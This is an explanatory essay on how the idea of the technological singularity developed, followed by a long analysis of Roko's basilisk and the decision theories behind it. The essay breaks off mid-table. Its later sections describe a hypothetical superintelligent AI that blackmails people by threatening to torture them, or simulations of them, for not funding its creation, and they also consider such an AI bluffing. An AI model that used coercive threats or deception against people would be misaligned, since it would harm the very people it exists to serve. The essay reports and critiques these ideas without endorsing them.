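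Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and then challenged the speed of the change Vinge described. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become unimaginable to us if they kept improving their technology for a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took the argument to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he saw two problems with it. Progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years although brains had not, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

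Finney suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, if total computing power kept growing at its present rate, it might double only every two years, which did not look fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

The closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth, in Hanson's opinion, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines equal to them then take over the work. The machines need two years of their own time for the next doubling, but they now run twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The doubling after that takes six months. The periods add up as

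2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the formula gives infinite speed at the end of the fourth year. This is hyperbolic growth, produced by a definite mechanism.

Hanson doubted that the assumption behind the series matched history. If more research effort shortens the doubling time in proportion, the doubling time should have fallen over the previous half-century as more people worked on computer hardware. Hanson did not think it had, and he asked whether anyone had the figures. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, never as a realistic forecast. He was nonetheless extremely confident in the conclusion. He believed that with as much computing power as a human brain and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between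 an hour and a year later.

Vinge was less certain. When asked for odds, he said the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff in a world of many small interconnected computers. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson complained that these opinions about speed were not part of Vinge's concept, which seemed to amount to big changes once superhumans arrive. He gave up on a focused discussion with "O.K. Uncle". In another post headed *Singularity*, he wrote that he had chosen a single author's version to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

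Hanson thought a great acceleration was possible. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) modelled world growth as depending on the supply of investment. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment, while in a fast mode the only limit is the world's wealth. Historical trends suggested to him that the economy might switch from the slow mode to the fast one in roughly a century and a half.

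### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence was a large collection of graphs. LessWrong's page on the singularity lists typical examples, including exponential improvements in the number of transistors on a chip, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

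He explained these graphs with what he called the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so improvements lead to further improvements. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches its limits, but by then the pressure to do better has produced a replacement. Computing passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of a calculation kept falling throughout. Kurzweil therefore argued that the overall trend is much smoother than the history of any one invention.

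The book's two main dates come from extending such trends. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would match human intelligence and be able to pass for a person in conversation. He based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a comparison with the human brain, which he estimated performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains would therefore perform 10²⁶. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much computing power. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second every year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

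Kurzweil picked 2045 because a billionfold margin seemed to him a profound enough change, not because anything special happens to this exponential curve at that point. If he had settled for a millionfold margin, the date would have been about ten years earlier, assuming capacity doubles every year. The calculation covers only hardware, so it needs a separate argument that software will keep up. In the world Vinge imagined in his "Counterpoint", software does not keep up.

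Kurzweil's picture differs from Good's, as his dates show. In Good's argument, progress speeds up once a machine can design a better machine. Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach the human level in 2029 and that the singularity would come sixteen years later. If those machines took over the research and sped it up as Good expected, progress should accelerate sharply soon after 2029, and a projection from human-paced progress would no longer apply. Kurzweil did discuss machines that improve themselves, but he treated them as part of the long acceleration. He also expected people to merge with their technology and become superhuman themselves, instead of being left far behind.

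Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, had already described a weakness in this way of forecasting. He argued that people look at whatever is growing fastest at the time and then see all of history as leading up to it. They had done this with population and then with energy use, and both had slowed down. He considered a projection without an analysis of the mechanism only an exercise, like his calculation of how soon his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy's height kept doubling every five years. Kurzweil does offer a mechanism, in which a new technology replaces each exhausted one. The history of computing supports this, but it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will always be ready in time.

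In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law of accelerating returns, both of his dates, and the merger, in which tiny devices would link human brains to computers elsewhere and greatly extend the brains' capacity. Few forecasts in this field have stayed the same for nineteen years, and the one for 2029 can be tested soon.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) was annoyed that people kept mixing these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". He divided them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

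The accelerating-change school holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so predictions based on the recent past underestimate how much will change. The event-horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then be stranger than most science fiction. The intelligence-explosion school adds that smarter minds would be better at making minds smarter, creating a feedback loop. A person can believe all three core claims, and each makes the others more plausible, but the schools' stronger claims are harder to reconcile.

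| School | Strong claim | What would refute it | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date human-level AI and other thresholds | Long trends that break, or thresholds that come decades off schedule | With the event horizon: a predictable curve cannot also be an unforeseeable break |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Nobody can predict anything about a world with minds smarter than ours | Detailed forecasts of such a world that prove correct | With the intelligence explosion: that school predicts what the new minds will do, namely improve themselves |
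| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, up to superintelligence | AI that does all the research while its gains shrink from round to round | With accelerating change: progress at machine speed would leave the old curve behind |

Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, therefore contradicts both of the other schools. She forecasts what superhuman minds will achieve, and she assumes they will work no faster than human engineers.

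Yudkowsky illustrated the event-horizon claim with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next, you would have to play as well as it did. The example also shows how the claim can fail, because even a weak player who couldn't guess Deep Blue's moves against a beginner could have predicted with near certainty that it would win. If we know what a capable agent is trying to achieve, we can often predict the outcome more easily than the steps. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence whose goals we knew, as Bostrom had argued in 1998.

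For the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which everything depends on whether each event causes more than one other on average. If every improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements, the total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 10

and the process dies out after producing ten improvements for every one that people started with. At 0.99 the total is 100. At anything above 1 it grows until something outside the process stops it. Early on, the difference is hard to see. After ten rounds, a process with a ratio of 0.99 still yields about 0.90 improvements per round and one with a ratio of 1.01 yields about 1.10. After a thousand rounds, the first yields practically nothing and the second yields about 21,000. This ratio puts a number on the premise missing from Good's argument, but Yudkowsky offered no measurement of it.

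Yudkowsky's scheme simplifies the history. LessWrong repeats his assignment of one main thinker to each school, but Vinge belongs to at least two of them. In 1993 Vinge described a runaway and quoted Good to explain it, and by 1998 he had softened the claim of unpredictability that Yudkowsky chose him to represent. Yudkowsky also called the event horizon the original meaning, arguing that Vinge coined the word. But the remark that Ulam reported in 1958 predates Vinge's use and concerns accelerating technology.

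Others had already tried to sort the meanings. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg distinguished a transformation into something more than human, a limit on prediction, and an inflection point at which progress is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflection point because it was only a definition, and he wrote that a school of thought needs premises that lead to a conclusion. His division lasted because it lets readers ask what evidence each claim would need.

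### The institutions that took the name

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with funding from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute originally aimed to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years, Yudkowsky became convinced that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. In 2006 it helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, where Kurzweil spoke. The summit became an annual conference that brought together researchers, investors and enthusiasts under the name "Singularity", whichever of the three claims they meant by it.

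Singularity University came from the accelerating-change side. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 at a NASA research park in California, and the first students arrived in 2009. It ran short programmes for entrepreneurs and executives on fast-improving technologies such as computing, biotechnology and robotics, and did not award degrees. It therefore presented the singularity as a reason to update business plans, while the other organisation used the word for a possible catastrophe.

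### The charge of religion

Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the moment when, some Christians believe, God will take believers up to heaven. Singularity enthusiasts similarly speak of a coming date after which old rules no longer apply and superhuman beings may grant immortality. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, as things that smart people believe and he finds preposterous.

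Sympathetic writers had raised the same worry earlier. In 1998 the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long series of hopes for transcendence through knowledge, which included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, cheap nuclear power and space colonies. But he then wrote that he believed a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a clear example of the wishful thinking critics suspect, since it gives a reason to hope for a singularity but no evidence that one will happen.

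Yudkowsky listed "geek religion" as a dreaded fourth meaning, which he said people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity. He replied that the three schools have arguments, and that critics who laugh at the conclusion have usually encountered none of them. This is a fair reply, because an idea can appeal to the same longings as a religion and still be true, and an objector has to show which premise is false. But it doesn't explain why so many people accept the premises on thin evidence, and the comparison with religion may help explain that.

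Vinge gave a more self-critical answer. He suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he thought any researcher who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. Yudkowsky had argued in his commentary that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge found this view attractive but observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the two claims are sometimes both true, and that the way to find out is to compare the scenarios with events as they unfold.

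By that standard, the charge fits some versions better than others. Kurzweil's prediction of a machine in 2029 can be checked that year, but there is no way to test in advance the strong claim that nobody can know anything about what follows the singularity. Sandberg complained that this claim shuts down inquiry in the same way as an appeal to the will of God. People later compared the basilisk to religion too, because it involves punishment by an all-powerful being.

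### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

Even friendly readers found the word awkward. The programmer Peter McCluskey suggested in 1998 that its mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was that it falsely implied that something becomes infinite, though he noted that "transcendence" sounded religious too.

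Many researchers went back to Good's phrase. "Intelligence explosion" describes a process, so people can discuss whether it will happen without also taking a position on immortality or the limits of prediction. Yudkowsky called his long 2013 analysis of the subject *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Bostrom called his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and explained in it that "singularity" had acquired too many meanings and an almost millenarian air, and that he could be clearer without it. "Superintelligence" leaves open how such a system arises and how quickly, which suits a writer mainly interested in what it would do. "Intelligence explosion" remains in technical use. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies explosions by which parts of AI development the machines take over.

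The Singularity Institute also had a more mundane reason to change its name. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and it agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

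## July 2010: the argument in Roko's post

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an essay titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It was about how donors could fund work against human extinction without ruining their private lives. Roko was a prolific and respected contributor to the forum, which Yudkowsky had founded. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account on the sceptics' website RationalWiki, he was also an intern at the Singularity Institute, as it was then called.

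### The altruist's burden and the lottery ticket

Roko had defined the burden a day earlier in another post, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. He argued that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, but charity has no such mechanism. A woman who gives away most of her income takes something from the few people close to her and spreads the benefit over billions, who each gain a tiny amount. Her friends and family notice and retaliate, while the billions give her nothing. Roko took this reasoning from public choice theory, the economic study of politics, which holds that a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake.

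Roko thought the penalty was heavier for people who worked on existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) because outsiders found the cause weird. His evidence was mostly personal. His relations with his family had suffered, and someone important in the field had a partner who pressed them to do less. He also cited psychological studies of status and courtship but admitted they were weak evidence. Some readers objected that altruists could find more sympathetic friends, or give 5% of their income and live very well. Roko agreed that giving a moderate amount could be better for a donor than giving nothing, but insisted that the amount best for the donor is smaller than the amount best for the world.

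Roko's trick for escaping the burden relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. If a lottery draw depends on quantum chance, anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. Roko proposed that donors buy a ticket and precommit to giving all the winnings to AI research. The donor would lose the price of the ticket and avoid conflict at home in nearly every branch, and would win a fortune and give it away in a very few. Roko answered "sure" when a reader asked whether he was actually doing all this.

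The trick does not create any money. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and one branch in 200 million wins $100 million. Averaged over all branches, each dollar spent on tickets brings in 50 cents, half as much as giving the dollar directly. The donor's advantage is that almost all the sacrifice falls in branches where she can easily afford it.

### The passage about donors

The famous passage describes a further danger for the same donors. Roko called it an "ominous possibility" that, "if a positive singularity does occur", the resulting "singleton" may have precommitted to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks but did not give 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. According to LessWrong, "singularity" here means an intelligence explosion and "singleton" means a superintelligent AI. A positive singularity is one that turns out well, so the AI in the passage is the one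 the institute hoped somebody would build.

That phrase is the original link between the singularity and the basilisk. Roko used "singularity" in Good's sense, since he needed a process that ends with a very powerful AI. His argument conflicts with the strong claim of Vinge's school that nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds. If that were true, no donor could foresee the punishment, so the threat could not influence anyone.

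The original threat also covers a narrower group than most retellings, which extend it to everyone who has heard of the AI and failed to help. Roko wrote that the future might be full of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem in 2010, and a "living hell" for many of those working on it, "say, the least generous half". This does not quite fit with a threshold of 100%, which would condemn practically every donor he knew of. A day earlier, he had written that he knew of nobody who had given even 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity.

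Roko also meant the lottery ticket to protect donors from this. A donor who had precommitted to donating her winnings would give an enormous sum in some branch, and Roko hoped the AI would accept that as her full contribution.

The underlying idea predated Roko's post. In March 2010 another contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had written about "acausal blackmail", which Yudkowsky had described at a decision theory workshop at the institute. The term covers threats like the basilisk's, which work only if the victim foresees them. Roko reported that one person at the institute was already having terrible nightmares about punishment by a future AI.

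### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

An AI cannot cause a donation that was made decades before it existed. Roko's argument therefore needs a theory of rational choice that can take into account more than what an action causes. LessWrong introduces such theories with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, your opponent is an exact copy of you.

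| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the copy |
| You defect | $15 for you, $0 for the copy | $1 each |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. LessWrong describes it as the most popular theory among working decision theorists. An agent who follows CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed, because her own choice cannot affect it. If the copy cooperates, she gets $15 by defecting and only $10 by cooperating. If the copy defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each of them gets $1.

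But both players know they will make the same move. The two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects cannot occur, so the choice is between $10 each and $1 each. A CDT agent defects because she compares her options as if the copy's move could stay the same while hers changed.

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) to deal with such cases. IFLScience quotes its central rule, which is that agents should choose as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out. If you enter 7 × 8 on two calculators of the same model, neither causes the other to show 56, but both displays depend on the same design. Similarly, a TDT agent treats her decision as the result of a computation that is also running in the copy. If the result is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $10, so she cooperates.

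The opponent need not be an exact copy. Suppose that he makes the same move as you with probability q, and that you count this correlation when you compare your options. On average you get

cooperating: 10q

defecting: 15(1 − q) + q = 15 − 14q

Cooperation is better when q is above 0.625. If the two moves are unrelated, q is 0.5, and defecting pays $8 on average while cooperating pays $5. Cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent is called "superrationality", a name the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld traces to Douglas Hofstadter. However, TDT requires that both players use the theory and know that they both do, so a record of matching moves is not enough.

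The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent who follows it chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing she might observe, and sticks to it. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would give it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

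Paying now can only lose you $100, so a CDT agent refuses, and so does a TDT agent who reasons from the fact that the coin has landed tails. A UDT agent compares the policies as they stood before the toss. Being someone who pays is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. She therefore pays, even though she knows that she has lost the toss. Roko's AI would need the same willingness to bear a cost after the event because the policy as a whole was a good one.

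Both theories were unfinished. In his long paper on TDT, Yudkowsky postponed formally presenting the algorithm, and UDT is still not fully formalised. Roko was therefore working out the consequences of a theory that nobody had yet stated precisely.

### Alice, Bob and a threat from the future

Agents can be correlated even if they live at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1 million in an opaque box if it predicts that you will take only the opaque box, and otherwise leaves that box empty. You then take either the opaque box or both boxes. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so a CDT agent takes both. If the predictor is nearly perfect, that agent almost always leaves with $1,000, while a TDT agent takes only the opaque box and almost always leaves with $1 million.

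LessWrong explains Roko's argument with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, but she is certain that he will one day exist, and she knows his source code exactly. Bob's program produces things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she has not. Because Alice can predict what Bob will do in either case, it seems that she has to leave him the money, even though he has not yet been built and has never sent her a message.

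Alice plays the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Bob, though the more advanced machine, is the player whom she has predicted. When his turn comes, the money is either there or not, just as the opaque box is either full or empty. If it isn't there, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off and cannot bring the money back. He can gain only by being the sort of agent who carries it out anyway, because Alice looked for that in his code.

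The threat therefore depends mainly on how Bob makes decisions. If he followed CDT, he would see no point in punishing or rewarding a choice Alice had already made. She could see this in his code and would ignore him. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can take into account that Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head, so his decision and her prediction of it are correlated.

Alice herself does not need an unusual decision theory. Given what she knows about Bob, leaving the money will cause him to treat her well, so even a CDT agent could choose to leave it. Suppose that leaving the money is as bad for her as losing $10, and that what Bob would otherwise do is as bad as losing $50. If she is certain that Bob will exist and act as his code says, she leaves the money. If she thinks the chance of this is 10%, the expected harm is $5, which is less than $10, so she keeps the money; she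 would break even at a 20% chance.

In the game against a copy, both players are better off cooperating than if they had both defected, whereas here Alice would be better off if Bob had no such policy. The ability to keep a commitment lets agents trust each other, but it also seems to let one of them make a credible threat. Even if a theory can explain why Bob would threaten Alice, it does not by itself show that she should give in.

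### The AI's goal

Roko was worried about an AI that, unlike Bob's program, had a specific and apparently excellent purpose, which was to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky had proposed this goal in 2004 because people do not know exactly what they value and their moral views change. If engineers in 1750 had built a superintelligence and given it their society's values, it might have preserved slavery indefinitely. An AI that pursued CEV would instead do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. "Extrapolated" refers to this projection of people's current wishes, and "coherent" to the points on which the projected wishes agree.

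Yudkowsky called such a well-designed machine a "Friendly AI", meaning that it preserves human values, not necessarily that it is obedient or pleasant to deal with. He later said CEV had been obsolete since the year he proposed it, but according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for the Friendly AI.

Nobody had written a program for CEV, so Roko could not derive its behaviour from a specification. He wrote only that punishing donors "seems to be what CEV" might do if it made decisions acausally. Later versions of the argument often present the punishment as certain.

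### The steps of the argument

In order, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that pursues CEV wants to come into existence as soon as possible. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could save many of them.
2. It reasons acausally, so it takes into account what people in the past would predict about its policies.
3. Some of those people think about the AI carefully enough to predict it. Roko claimed that readers of his argument would be especially likely to do so, because they would have a better chance of simulating its code in their heads.
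4. If they predict that it will punish donors who hold back, they will give more money, and the AI will arrive sooner or be more likely to arrive at all.
5. The AI therefore adopts the policy of punishing them.

The AI's early arrival is valuable only because of what it would do with the extra time. If arriving a day sooner let it prevent all of that day's deaths, it would save 150,000 lives. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent interested only in total well-being might accept it for the sake of a larger benefit. The argument therefore also assumes that CEV would accept this trade, though it is far from obvious that people who knew more and had thought longer would want anyone tormented for their benefit.

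Many of the donors might die before the AI existed. According to RationalWiki, the AI would punish simulations of them, which matters to a donor only if she regards an accurate simulation of herself as herself. Yudkowsky held a view of this kind. Donors who lived to see the singularity could fear punishment without holding this view.

### When the policy would pay

The step from "punishment would influence donors" to "the AI adopts the policy" depends on the size of the effect. Let d be the extra help that the policy draws out, as a share of everything that potential donors could give. Let G be the value to the AI of receiving all of that help, and K the cost of carrying out the punishments. The policy pays only if

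d × G > K

With illustrative values of 1,000 for G and 1 for K, the results are:

| Extra help (d) | Gain (d × G) | Cost (K) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If G is large, the policy is worthwhile even if the threat has only a very weak influence on donors. At d = 0.01, the threat draws out only 1% of the help that people could give, but the benefit to the AI is still ten times K. If d is zero, the policy brings no benefit, however large G is, and the AI loses K.

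CDT differs from TDT and UDT, which philosophers call logical decision theories, over what to count in d. Once the AI exists, the donors have already given whatever they were going to give. An AI that follows CDT therefore sets d at zero, because punishing them cannot change the donations. This holds even if terror made them give everything they had, because they were responding to their own prediction and not to the punishment itself. An AI that follows UDT compares a policy of punishing with a policy of not punishing, and sets d at the difference between what people would have given if they had correctly predicted each one. That difference is above zero only if donors could tell the policies apart and would have acted on what they saw. Most of the published objections amount to reasons for thinking that one of these conditions fails.

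The disutility K of carrying out the threat would also be higher for a benevolent AI than for an indifferent one. Electricity and computing time might be trivial to a superintelligence, but the people it tormented would be among those whose wishes it was built to respect, so their suffering would add to K. K would also rise as the threat became less effective, because the AI would have to punish more people. It would have nobody to punish if every donor gave everything, but would have to punish 99% of them if the threat moved only 1%.

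The same calculation explains why reading about the idea was supposed to be dangerous. The AI could apply the condition to each person separately. For someone who has never thought about such a machine, d is zero, because no policy the AI adopted could have changed what that person did. Punishing them would achieve nothing, which is why Roko expected people who ignored the subject to enjoy the future in peace. For a donor who has thought it through and is inclined to give more out of fear, d is above zero, and the donor becomes worth threatening. Roko recognized this consequence, writing that donors could respond to the possibility by giving even more, but that an AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" people who reasoned in that way.

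### What Roko concluded

Roko used Yudkowsky's decision theory to argue against Yudkowsky's proposed goal for AI. LessWrong summarises his conclusion as a warning never to build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated wishes, because it would damage the values it was supposed to serve. Retellings usually end with nearly the opposite advice, which is to help build the AI before it is too late.

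The confusion is understandable because both conclusions start from the same claim, that if people build an AI of this kind, it will punish those who knew about the risks and did too little. Someone who takes the AI's arrival for granted may conclude that she had better help. Roko thought people still had a choice and found the punishment monstrous, so he concluded that they should build something else. When a reader pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to raise money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

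A single frightened donor might still have a reason to contribute if she expects the project to succeed with or without her, because refusing will not prevent the AI from existing and may expose her to its punishment. But if all the donors and researchers refuse together, nobody builds the AI and it can't punish anyone. Each person could have a reason to contribute to an outcome they would all prefer to avoid, much as two CDT players in a prisoner's dilemma end up with $1 each. Roko offered the lottery ticket as an answer for the individual donor and addressed his warning about CEV to the people choosing the design.

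Designers could block the policy by building an AI that follows CDT, for which d would always be zero, although such an AI would also defect against its own copies. Or they could give the AI a goal under which tormenting people was so bad that K exceeded any possible gain. In the comments, Roko suggested replacing CEV with something that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". By "x-risk reducers" he meant people who work or donate to reduce existential risks. Read literally, his proposal would still let the AI threaten everyone else.

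## Why the argument is widely rejected

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 post on LessWrong, Rob Bensinger reports that other users promptly rejected Roko's argument, both as a reason to oppose work on AI safety and as a reason to support it. One commenter on the post still defended the argument as fundamentally correct if a future AI can torture people even after their deaths, has broadly utilitarian values, and uses a decision theory that takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Critics have attacked these assumptions and another that the commenter didn't list, that people today can know enough about such a machine for its policies to influence them.

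### Punishment after the event

The simplest objection is that the AI would have no motive. Once it exists, people have already given or kept their money, so tormenting them would use up resources and change nothing. In a 2014 Reddit statement, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the argument. The objection rules out punishment by any AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT).

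Agents sometimes carry out threats that no longer benefit them. Revenge usually leaves the avenger worse off, but a reputation for it deters attackers. A reader in the 2015 discussion described a shopper who always drives to the cheapest store in a wide area, even when the trip costs more than she saves. This makes nearby stores compete with distant ones on price, but only if she really is willing to lose money on the drive. An AI with a logical decision theory could likewise accept a loss from punishing people because the policy benefits it overall. Yudkowsky accepted this and pointed out that most decision theories that reject defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection that an AI would gain nothing by carrying out the basilisk's threat.

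The reply works only if the AI uses a logical decision theory from the start. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite its own code. If someone is about to copy the agent and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it will first rewrite itself to cooperate. However, it makes such changes only for situations that begin after the rewrite. Donors in 2010 made their predictions before any such AI existed, so an AI that started with CDT would have no reason to punish them, however much it later improved itself. The objection therefore defeats Roko's argument for any AI that starts with CDT, but not for one designed with a logical decision theory.

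### What donors can know about the AI

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge they would need to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. Under the theory he had proposed, two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if they know certain things about each other.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates how much two agents may need to know about each other to cooperate without causal contact. It studies programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots on separate computers can each finish the proof before the other has printed its answer, so they cooperate without causal contact.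 Each can do this because it has the other's entire program and enough computing time to complete the proof. Roko's donors could not examine the superintelligence's program, because nobody had written it.

Donors would also have to rule out a bluff. The AI does best if the threat of punishment makes donors give generously but it never punishes anyone, since punishing would use resources and gain it nothing. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the AI cooperates by punishing as threatened and defects by quietly skipping the punishment. A donor who cannot tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one should therefore expect a bluff.

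One participant in the 2015 discussion saw a contradiction here, since a superintelligence clever enough to deceive people should be able to make them believe its threat. Another replied that it could do so once it existed, but that the threat has to convince people before then. Until it exists, people have only their own rough mental picture of it, which isn't clever enough to trick them.

This objection bears directly on Roko's condition that the policy pays only if d × G > K, where d is the extra help that the policy draws out. Suppose that donors who expect punishment give an extra 10% of what they could. Let a be the share of donors who expect punishment if the AI really is going to punish, and b the share who expect it if the AI is not. Then

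d = 0.1 × (a − b)

With the earlier illustrative values of 1,000 for G and 1 for K, the results are:

| Expect punishment if it is coming (a) | Expect punishment if it is not coming (b) | Extra help (d) | Net result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.1 | +99 |
| 31% | 30% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, nearly a third of donors are frightened and give more, but the AI still gains nothing by punishing, because those donors would have been just as frightened of an AI that never punished anyone. This is the realistic case, since people fear the basilisk because they have read about it, and what they read in 2010 does not depend on what a machine does decades later.

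DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem are not real ones, because information the agent already has "screens off" the apparent correlation between its choice and another agent's. Similarly, once you know that a donor's fear came from a forum post, the fear gives you no further evidence about the AI.

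The best reply is that a little knowledge might be enough. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind can arise when one player predicts the other with only 90% accuracy. If the benefit of an early arrival is vast, a tiny difference d between a and b could make punishment worthwhile. If G is a trillion and K is still 1, d would need to be only one in a trillion.

At that scale, however, even the sign of d is uncertain. Donors who somehow detected a real torturer might give more, or they might try to stop the project, as Roko wanted to do. In the second case, the threat makes the AI less likely to exist, and a larger G increases its loss. This is the most damaging objection to Roko's version because it applies whatever decision theory the AI uses.

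### Refusing as a policy

If an AI can commit itself to carrying out threats, its victims may be able to commit themselves to ignoring them. Bensinger makes this point against Roko, who considered how a logical decision theory would help the AI but not what the person it threatens should do under the same theory.

To illustrate the value of refusing, Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the AI's source code and can perfectly predict its actions develops a computer virus. If the virus activates, the researcher and the AI will each lose at least $150 million. The AI can prevent this by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

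A CDT trader that finds the virus already released pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and therefore releases the virus. A trader that chooses the best overall policy would refuse to pay even if the virus had been released. The researcher predicts this refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the trader loses nothing.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out a successor to timeless decision theory, describes how such an agent would reason. When the agent receives a blackmailer's demand and considers refusing, it imagines a world in which the demand never arrived. The blackmailer decided whether to send the demand by predicting the result of this same reasoning, so imagining that world makes sense, even though it sounds absurd once the demand has arrived.

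Refusing to pay can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes mispredicts what a trader will do. Suppose that a trader known to pay always meets the virus and loses $100 million. A trader known to refuse meets it only when the researcher makes a mistake, with probability e, and then loses $150 million, so the average loss is $150 million × e. Refusing costs less on average as long as e is below two-thirds.

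Yudkowsky later described a less rigid strategy, using the ultimatum game. Two people can share $10 if they agree on a division, and otherwise both get nothing. He considers $5 each fair. If a rival demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival then makes just under 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and would have done at least as well by asking for $5. The same rule covers larger demands:

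| Rival demands | Chance of agreement (just under) | Rival's average gain (just under) | Refuser's average gain (just under) |
|---|---|---|---|
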